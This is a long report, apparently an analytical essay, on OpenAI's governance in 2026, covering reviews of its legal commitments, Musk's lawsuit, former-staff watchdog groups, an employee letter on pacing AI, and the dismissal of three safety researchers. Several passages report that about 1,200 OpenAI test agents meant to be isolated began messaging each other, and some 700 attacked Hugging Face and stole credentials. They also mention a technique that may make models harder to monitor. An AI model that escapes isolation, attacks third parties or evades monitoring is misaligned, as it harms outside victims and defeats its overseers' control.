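| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
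| Uncertain | 1 | Policies on conflicts of interest and committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; the first yearly report |

The eight presumptions in the table make up two fifths of the commitments. In these cases, the reviewers had found no sign of a violation but had no way to check. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval rights, so outsiders do not know which decisions need the committee's approval.

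The review focuses on an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that it was testing, and had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole its internal credentials. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required."

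The campaign argues that these were decisions in which OpenAI had promised to consider only the mission. Its rating, "potentially noncompliant," is suitably cautious, because an avoidable accident suggests poor judgment or poor monitoring but does not show that anyone put shareholders first. To establish that, investigators would need to know why staff let the tests continue and whether they told the safety committee, and neither is public. There is also some evidence that the committee works. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two model releases, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance.

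The reviewers also found a problem with how OpenAI was complying with SB 53. The law penalizes a large developer that does not follow its own published safety plan, which had seemed to answer Jacob Hilton's worry about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But in May 2026, OpenAI published a separate, narrower Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. The older framework provides for outside tests, covers models used only internally, and requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. Under the new one, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and most of the rules apply only to models released to customers. If the state can enforce only the narrower plan, employees who report a broken safety promise have lost much of the protection that SB 53 seemed to give them.

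The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." That is a strange description of a body with the power to halt a release. The safety committee's members are part-time directors, and without staff they probably depend on the company for information.

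On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the nonprofit answered one of the campaign's open questions by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second nonprofit-only director. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021 but had not signed any of the joint documents of 2024 and 2025. The nonprofit's other nine directors still sat on both boards.

EyesOnOpenAI kept up its own pressure in May 2026 by asking Bonta to reopen the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial and to order an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. In July, writing in Fortune (2026), it described a letter asking the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks before selling shares to the public. These requests were partly about who controls the company, which brought the charities closer to the concerns of former staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Orson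 Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk."

*OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026 and apparently the coalition's work, is harsher than the campaign's review and less careful. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, had already closed in 2024. On the nonprofit's control, the campaign rates OpenAI as compliant because the nonprofit still has the power to choose directors. The report card says OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent," since nearly everyone who would use that power also sits on the company's board. Both descriptions are accurate, but the attorneys general can enforce only what the agreements require, and the agreements allow the overlap. Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face incident,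 and the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October.

### Who keeps the campaign going

Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich signed the September update for LASST, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail signed it for Encode. None of them signed as a former OpenAI employee, down from ten former staff on the campaign's documents in April 2025.

Former staff may have helped without signing, but lawyers could have written the review without speaking to any of them. It draws on trial transcripts, OpenAI's own reports, news articles and a published investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

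The groups needed former staff more in the spring of 2025, when the attorneys general had a decision to make and the campaign needed public attention. Goldman's article about the April letter mentioned ex-OpenAI employees in its headline, and few newspapers would have given the same coverage to a letter from Encode and LASST alone. Monitoring 20 legal commitments is slower, attracts less notice, and suits people who do it for a living. Most former staff had no professional reason to take it on.

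The campaign therefore depends on two small organizations and their donors. The nonprofit the organizations monitor had become the largest charity in the United States by December 2026, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

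## Former staff in 2026: trial testimony and new watchdog organizations

In 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified against the company in court, and three other former employees, Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, started new organizations. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls it. Nobody signed the September 2026 review of OpenAI's commitments as a former employee.

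### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Campbell was one of the 12 former employees whose April 2025 brief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused. On 7 May 2026, Campbell testified for Musk before the same judge, and this time OpenAI's lawyers could question her.

She told the jury that OpenAI's mission had attracted her and that, while she worked there, the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. She also described the closure of the AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024, which led her to leave. She said that without the kind of work the team did, it would be "difficult to achieve the mission." The Mendocino Voice also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded it in May of that year.

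Campbell had said much the same in her farewell message to colleagues in 2024, long before Musk's lawyers called her, which makes her account more credible.

One of Campbell's examples was a model released in India before it had gone through a safety review, apparently the disputed Bing test that Daniel Kokotajlo had described in 2024. She was testifying under oath and already worked at OpenAI when the test took place in 2022, but it is unclear how much of it she saw herself.

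People outside the safety teams told the jury about a second skipped review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Former director Tasha McCauley made a similar accusation in her video deposition. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His point is also the best argument for taking the India case seriously, since nobody has shown that the test hurt anyone. If a company skips reviews of models that turn out to be harmless, its board can't be confident that it will review a dangerous one.

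OpenAI's lawyers, cross-examining Campbell, asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Whether she is right depends on what the mission requires. A nonprofit that only studied AGI's risks and advised governments could manage with far less computing power than OpenAI uses. But if OpenAI has to build AGI itself in order to make it safe, it needs that computing power and investors to fund it. Even safety research can take a lot of computing power, and the Superalignment team complained that it had not received the share it was promised.

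Five days later Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, gave the jury a different account. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he testified, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He said about 200 people worked on safety at the company and described how they trained models to answer properly and monitored how the models were used after release.

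Kolter joined the board in August 2024, a few months before Campbell left, so the two were mostly describing different periods, and they were also describing different work. OpenAI could employ 200 people to test and monitor its products and still have closed both teams that studied longer-term problems. Kolter's figure is evidence against the charge that OpenAI neglected safety in general, but it doesn't address Campbell's narrower complaint about the loss of that longer-term work.

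But she also said that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. This was awkward for Musk, who had presented himself to the jury as a champion of AI safety. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had already suggested, over hours of questioning, that Musk worried more about AI whenever someone else was in charge of it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) pointed out that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children, which nobody had mentioned in court that week.

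Joshua Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about Musk's departure from the board in February 2018. Musk told the staff that he would pursue AGI elsewhere, and when Achiam objected that racing to build it was reckless, Musk called him a "jackass." Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety. Musk's lawyer then had Achiam confirm that his stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million. That stake is a reason to treat his testimony with some caution, but he would have found it hard to invent a quarrel that took place in front of the whole staff.

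### The verdict

The nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He filed the case in 2024, claiming breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, for which the time limit was two to three years. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had known about and supported plans for a for-profit subsidiary, and that he sued only after OpenAI had become a serious competitor to xAI.

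The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion. She agreed with the jury and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), which published part of the verdict form. They did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes two other issues the jurors did not decide, the claim that Microsoft had helped Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

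Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He was right that the court had not ruled on the substance of his case, but this also meant that the ruling did not support his claim that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal would be difficult because Musk's deadline to sue depends on what he knew and when, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot."

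The courts had now heard from former staff twice without having to decide whether their claims were true. In 2025 the judge refused their brief because she was deciding a question of law. Musk would have lost in 2026 even if Campbell's testimony was accurate in every detail.

Musk had asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, and enormous damages. Ending the for-profit status would have gone at least as far as the former staff's request to the attorneys general. After the verdict, the October 2025 agreements remained the main legal limit on what the company could do, and only the two attorneys general could enforce them.

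The trial also showed how Musk's case differed from that of the former staff. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer Randall Jackson replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it lacked the money to pursue. Schizer could say only that it might have had more. The Not For Private Gain letter offers a better answer to Jackson's question, arguing that no price could make up for lost control.

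### AVERI

Brundage announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. It promotes outside audits of advanced AI models and the companies that build them, and works on standards for those audits. Brundage called it a think tank. It does not plan to carry out audits itself, and he expected accounting firms, testing companies or startups to do them.

He traced the idea to his years at OpenAI, where he saw that AI companies decide for themselves how to check their safety. "They kind of write their own rules," he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The companies publish test results and hire outsiders to probe their models, but nobody makes them follow a common standard, so customers and governments have to take the results on trust.

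California's SB 53 does not require audits, so AVERI has to rely mostly on other kinds of pressure. Brundage hoped that large customers would demand audits before buying AI systems, insurers would require them before selling coverage, and investors would want them before putting billions of dollars into a company. He also suggested that an AI company that went public without an audit might face shareholder lawsuits if something later went wrong.

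Regular audits would also make the public less dependent on whistleblowers. An auditor with access to the company could check some of what only employees can see today, without anyone risking their career. But it would have to find suitable staff, and Brundage acknowledged that few people have the right mix of technical and policy knowledge. AI companies often hire those who do.

By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. That would have lasted about 14 months with everyone hired. It was still a large sum for this field, about 100 times what The Midas Project had taken in during the year before it published *The OpenAI Files*.

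The donors included Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, the investor Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer. Current and former employees of leading AI companies also gave money, though none were executives. Brundage said these were people who "know where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. Giving to AVERI is much less risky for an employee than signing an open letter, and it doesn't require disclosing anything or agreeing with every line of someone else's text. Kahn's article does not give the amounts these employees donated or the number who worked for OpenAI, so we cannot use the gifts to measure dissent inside the company.

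Some of AVERI's funders have a financial interest in how AI companies are audited. Many of the employee donors presumably hold equity in an AI company, the kind of interest Brundage warned about when he left OpenAI. The insurer would benefit from audits that showed which risks it was covering. Neither interest is a serious objection while AVERI only does research and argues publicly for its conclusions. These interests would matter more if companies or governments adopted AVERI's standards, because the standards would then determine how easily the donors' employers could pass.

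Brundage had signed neither the brief nor the Not For Private Gain letter, and AVERI applies his proposal to the whole industry. AVERI is better described as one former employee's project than as a continuation of the signers' campaign.

### Guidelight AI Standards

Guidelight AI Standards is more closely connected to the earlier campaigns. Adler and Hedley, who founded it in May 2026, had both signed the Not For Private Gain letter, which Hedley had helped write. Hedley left OpenAI before Adler arrived, so they cannot have met as colleagues there. Their shared interest in how the company was governed most likely brought them together later.

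Guidelight develops standards for how AI companies should behave and assesses their practices. This overlaps with AVERI's purpose, but AVERI concentrates on building a system in which other organizations assess the companies. At least one Guidelight researcher, Joe Kwon, came from AI safety and policy research elsewhere. According to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, he had worked at the research groups Forethought and GovAI, at MIT, and at the Korean company LG. It is unclear how much money Guidelight has or who provides it.

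Its founders had different experience. Adler knew how a company's safety process works from day to day, and Hedley had spent a year studying which of OpenAI's legal commitments outsiders could enforce. Writing a standard for AI companies takes both kinds of knowledge, because a company can easily satisfy a vague rule and will ignore one that its engineers cannot apply.

### The letter to SpaceX investors

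Guidelight's first public act was a letter to potential investors in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in a deal that valued the AI company at $250 billion, and was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, reportedly hoping to raise as much as $75 billion. Guidelight and its allies warned that the market might be overlooking xAI's risks. Investors "need more information to reasonably price it," they wrote, according to JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*.

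Encode, LASST and The Midas Project all joined the letter. The Not For Private Gain letter had three main authors, all from these organizations, which were still working together a year later. Their alliance had continued through OpenAI's subpoenas and beyond the end of the restructuring dispute, and it now had a different target.

This is good evidence that the organizations stayed in touch. It is much weaker evidence about former staff in general, because most of the 18 people who signed the joint documents of 2024 and 2025 have no known role in Guidelight. Signing a letter also takes an organization little work. The September review took far more, and only people from LASST and Encode signed it.

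The letter is also evidence against the idea that the groups were acting for Musk, which OpenAI suspected when it subpoenaed all three of Guidelight's partners in 2025. If Musk had been secretly paying them, they would have been using his money to warn people away from his own share sale while he wanted to raise tens of billions of dollars. It is hard to see why he would have put up with this. One could object that the groups wanted to look independent, and that asking for more disclosure is a mild form of attack. But they had also criticized Musk before the subpoenas, and Campbell criticized the safety record of Musk's company while testifying for his side. The simplest explanation is that the groups shared Musk's view of OpenAI's restructuring but also distrusted him.

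The letter does not rule out that a donor with ties to Musk gave money to one of these groups. Only the groups' full accounts could do that.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union-linked pension funds, raised similar concerns about SpaceX for more conventional reasons. It complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about what SpaceX had left out about xAI in its IPO filing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* noted that SOC owned no SpaceX stock. SOC's complaint suggests that safety groups can find allies among investors who may have no interest in AGI but care about lawsuits and bad management. Brundage hoped AVERI would find such allies too.

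### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, to its board and to its safety and security committee, which can halt the release of a model. The appointment gave him some formal power inside the company, while the new organizations were trying to influence AI companies from outside.

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked for the U.S. government's center for testing advanced AI.

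Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters because OpenAI had promised the attorneys general a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. As an observer, Christiano can hear what the company's directors discuss without sharing their responsibility to shareholders.

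OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, praised Christiano's rigor, and the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Christiano had warned of a real risk that humans could catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the near future. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

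Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) placed the appointment among a series of cases in which AI companies recruited senior officials, and reported criticism that the companies were trying to influence regulation. Christiano appears to have kept his government post as a senior technical adviser. The Foundation said he would recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The recusal makes it harder for him to favor OpenAI as an official, but even if everyone behaves well, the government loses one of its best-known experts on the work he had been doing for it.

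The timing was useful to OpenAI as well. Seven weeks earlier, it had disclosed that its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it faced an October deadline for naming a second nonprofit-only director. The company had to appoint someone, so the appointment itself is weak evidence of its intentions. Its choice of Christiano is stronger evidence, because the agreement did not require a safety researcher, let alone one who had publicly said that OpenAI's path was too dangerous.

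Christiano's appointment partly met Campbell's concern about the safety experience of the directors who joined after Altman's return. It gave the board a second safety specialist after Kolter, whose arrival in 2024 had already helped. But Christiano does not represent the former staff who campaigned. He can probably see documents that Encode and LASST did not have when they reviewed OpenAI's commitments, such as the contract that sets out the safety committee's powers. As a director, he would normally have to keep them confidential.

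## Current staff and the safety researchers dismissed in October 2026

While former staff were starting new organizations, hundreds of people who still worked at OpenAI signed a public letter called Pacing the Frontier. It came out on 28 July 2026, and employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies signed it too. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 330 of them from OpenAI and 267 anonymous. More people signed later, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter by three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, gives the final number from OpenAI as 394.

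### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

The signers wrote that leading AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the U.S. government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing, or pacing, automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The full text is in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

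This caution let people with very different opinions sign. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Joshua Achiam wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the text played down the danger. thezvi agreed, but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer people.

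Guidelight, the new organization of former OpenAI staff Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and Encode helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Adler and Hedley could not sign because the letter was for employees of AI companies. Several former colleagues who had moved to other companies signed, including Jan Leike, John Schulman, Todor Markov and Daniel Ziegler. Willison (2026) also lists Ilya Sutskever as a signatory.

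OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, were among the first people on the list. A year earlier, the company had subpoenaed Encode.

### How it compares with November 2023

In November 2023, 97 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The share who signed in 2026 was much smaller, though the exact figure depends on how many people worked there. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI hired at a steady rate, it had about 6,000 employees in late July, and the 394 signers would be between 6 and 7 percent. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, calculated 3.3 percent by dividing 350 early signers by the 10,473 LinkedIn profiles that named OpenAI as an employer. That is probably too low, since people are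 slow to update their profiles and some contractors may list the company.

Employees lost nothing by ignoring Pacing the Frontier, whereas their jobs and equity had seemed to depend on the 2023 letter. The smaller share therefore doesn't mean that they cared less about AI risk than they had about Altman.

The demands were also very different. The 2026 signers asked a government to prepare for a problem that no company could solve alone, rather than telling a board to resign, and they made no threats.

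They also did not oppose OpenAI's management. The company endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees who signed the 2023 letter defied the board, but they too supported Altman. Neither letter is therefore good evidence of how many employees would sign something Altman disliked. The best evidence is still the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which four current employees signed, all anonymously.

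Outside campaigners welcomed the new letter anyway. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said that such agreement among bitter rivals was a warning people should take seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo published estimates of how AI development might go that were substantially more hopeful than his earlier ones.

### The dismissals

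On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether humans can monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had signed Pacing the Frontier and, according to the three, had coined the term "pacing." Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organization OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

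OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) added that some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organization. The researchers gave their own accounts a week later, in posts on X and their joint letter.

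| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
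| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had been given it for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported a sensitive email within minutes of opening it by accident |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Nobody gave him details of what he had done wrong or put anything in writing.

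The company replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies," and called them a breach of trust. It has not published its evidence or a specific charge against each person. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If so, the researchers' accounts leave out part of the company's case, either because the researchers chose not to mention it or because nobody had told them about it.

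OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. But if the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, some of it presumably happened during that work, which partly supports Korbak's account of what he heard.

The two sides disagree less about what happened than about whether it was allowed. Korbak and Balesni say their work required close contact with outsiders, and the dispute is over what the rules permitted. Wang admits that she opened an email meant for an executive, and the dispute is over whether she did so by accident. The three wrote that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time," which makes OpenAI's claim of clear policies harder to believe, at least in Korbak's case. The argument also creates a problem for him, because someone working under unfinished rules can't be certain of having followed them.

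OpenAI's motive also remains unproven. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation," but he has published no document proving it. Their support for pacing is an unlikely reason, since OpenAI had endorsed the letter and its chief scientist had signed it. Their contacts with outside evaluators are a more plausible reason. A company can also punish a real violation more severely when the employee's work has become inconvenient. Testing that would require knowing how OpenAI treated other people who made similar mistakes. METR could at least say what Korbak had told it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

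Rumors made the dispute harder to follow. On 1 September the news site The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make models harder to monitor. The three dismissed researchers denied being the source and said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard that colleagues linked them to the sharing of a board-level memo. They said this assumption was mistaken and that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

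### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council because these bodies oversee safety at the company. Paul Christiano had joined the Safety and Security Committee a month earlier. The signers of the Right to Warn letter had wanted employees to have a reliable way to reach people responsible for safety. The three researchers wrote to the three bodies only after losing their jobs, and they also published their letter.

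They did not ask for their jobs back. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company. Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get continuing access like that of employees, and the three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict METR.
- OpenAI should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. As long as it relies on monitoring for safety, it should not go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder.
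- OpenAI should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with other organizations.

OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" supported them and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The first recommendation was easy for the company to accept because it had already made the promise. The second could be harder to follow, because a model that reasons in a form people cannot read might also be more capable. In a public statement that the three quoted, Pachocki had called the ability to monitor models "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction." The third is the easiest for outsiders to check. Written rules on contact with other organizations would also help people judge what Korbak and Balesni were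 supposed to have done wrong.

The letter ends with the slogan of November 2023, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote the letter, were not on the staff then. Employees in 2023 could pressure the company by threatening to leave, but the three had already lost their jobs and could only urge their former colleagues to "keep holding OpenAI to its mission."

### What had changed since 2024

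People who left OpenAI in early 2024 usually signed a lifelong agreement not to criticize it. The three researchers criticized it under their own names about a week after their dismissal. This fits OpenAI's May 2024 promise to drop such clauses from its standard exit paperwork, but the researchers may instead have refused to sign anything. They did not mention an exit agreement in their letter, and it is unclear what terms, if any, OpenAI offered them.

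They presumably still had to protect confidential information, which would explain why they described their work with outsiders in general terms. Balesni could hardly publish what he shared to prove it was harmless, so readers cannot tell what it was. Before OpenAI changed its contracts in 2024, they might also have lost their vested equity over the accusation.

The researchers named no lawyer, and it is unclear whether they had one. On X, Balesni invited OpenAI to "write to us directly" with any specific concerns. This is weak evidence that they had not hired a lawyer by then, since people with a lawyer normally ask the other side to write to the lawyer.

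California's SB 53 might have offered the three researchers only limited protection. The law covers reports to officials or inside the company, and METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Korbak's conversations with METR were therefore probably not protected, even if everything he passed on was true and important. The three would have a better claim if one of them had warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, but their letter does not describe such a warning.

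There is also no public evidence that Encode, Guidelight or earlier former staff helped with the letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni may not have needed help, since they already knew one another through a small profession, as did many who signed the joint documents of 2025. Before joining OpenAI, the three had together started a position paper on monitoring chains of thought, with contributors from several companies. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests AI models.

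Wang connected their case with earlier ones, writing that they "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." She may have been thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who lost their jobs in 2024 but did not publish a joint letter.

### From October to December

By early December 2026, no lawsuit or formal complaint by the three had become public. Neither current employees nor earlier former staff were known to have issued a joint statement about the dismissals, and OpenAI was not known to have introduced new rules on working with outside safety organizations.

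The researchers had warned that their colleagues were now afraid to speak, and the absence of a protest is consistent with that. But employees may also have believed the company, or felt that they knew too little to take sides. Employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July had their employer's approval. Anyone writing a letter in defense of Korbak, Wang and Balesni would have had to accuse OpenAI of lying about evidence they had not seen themselves.

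California sued OpenAI that autumn over its security, not over the dismissals. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, filed the suit on 16 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the OpenAI Foundation and the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and makes no employment claim.

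In one passage, the state's lawyers attribute a sentence about a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI to "current and former employees of OpenAI", which could give the impression that OpenAI staff had issued another joint warning. The same sentence appears in a statement Christiano made when he joined the Foundation's board. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of 'catastrophic' loss of control* quotes that statement.

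The lawsuit could still reveal more about the researchers' work. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. Korbak and Balesni saw part of the company's internal investigation, and the state could call them to testify, as Musk's lawyers did with Rosie Campbell.
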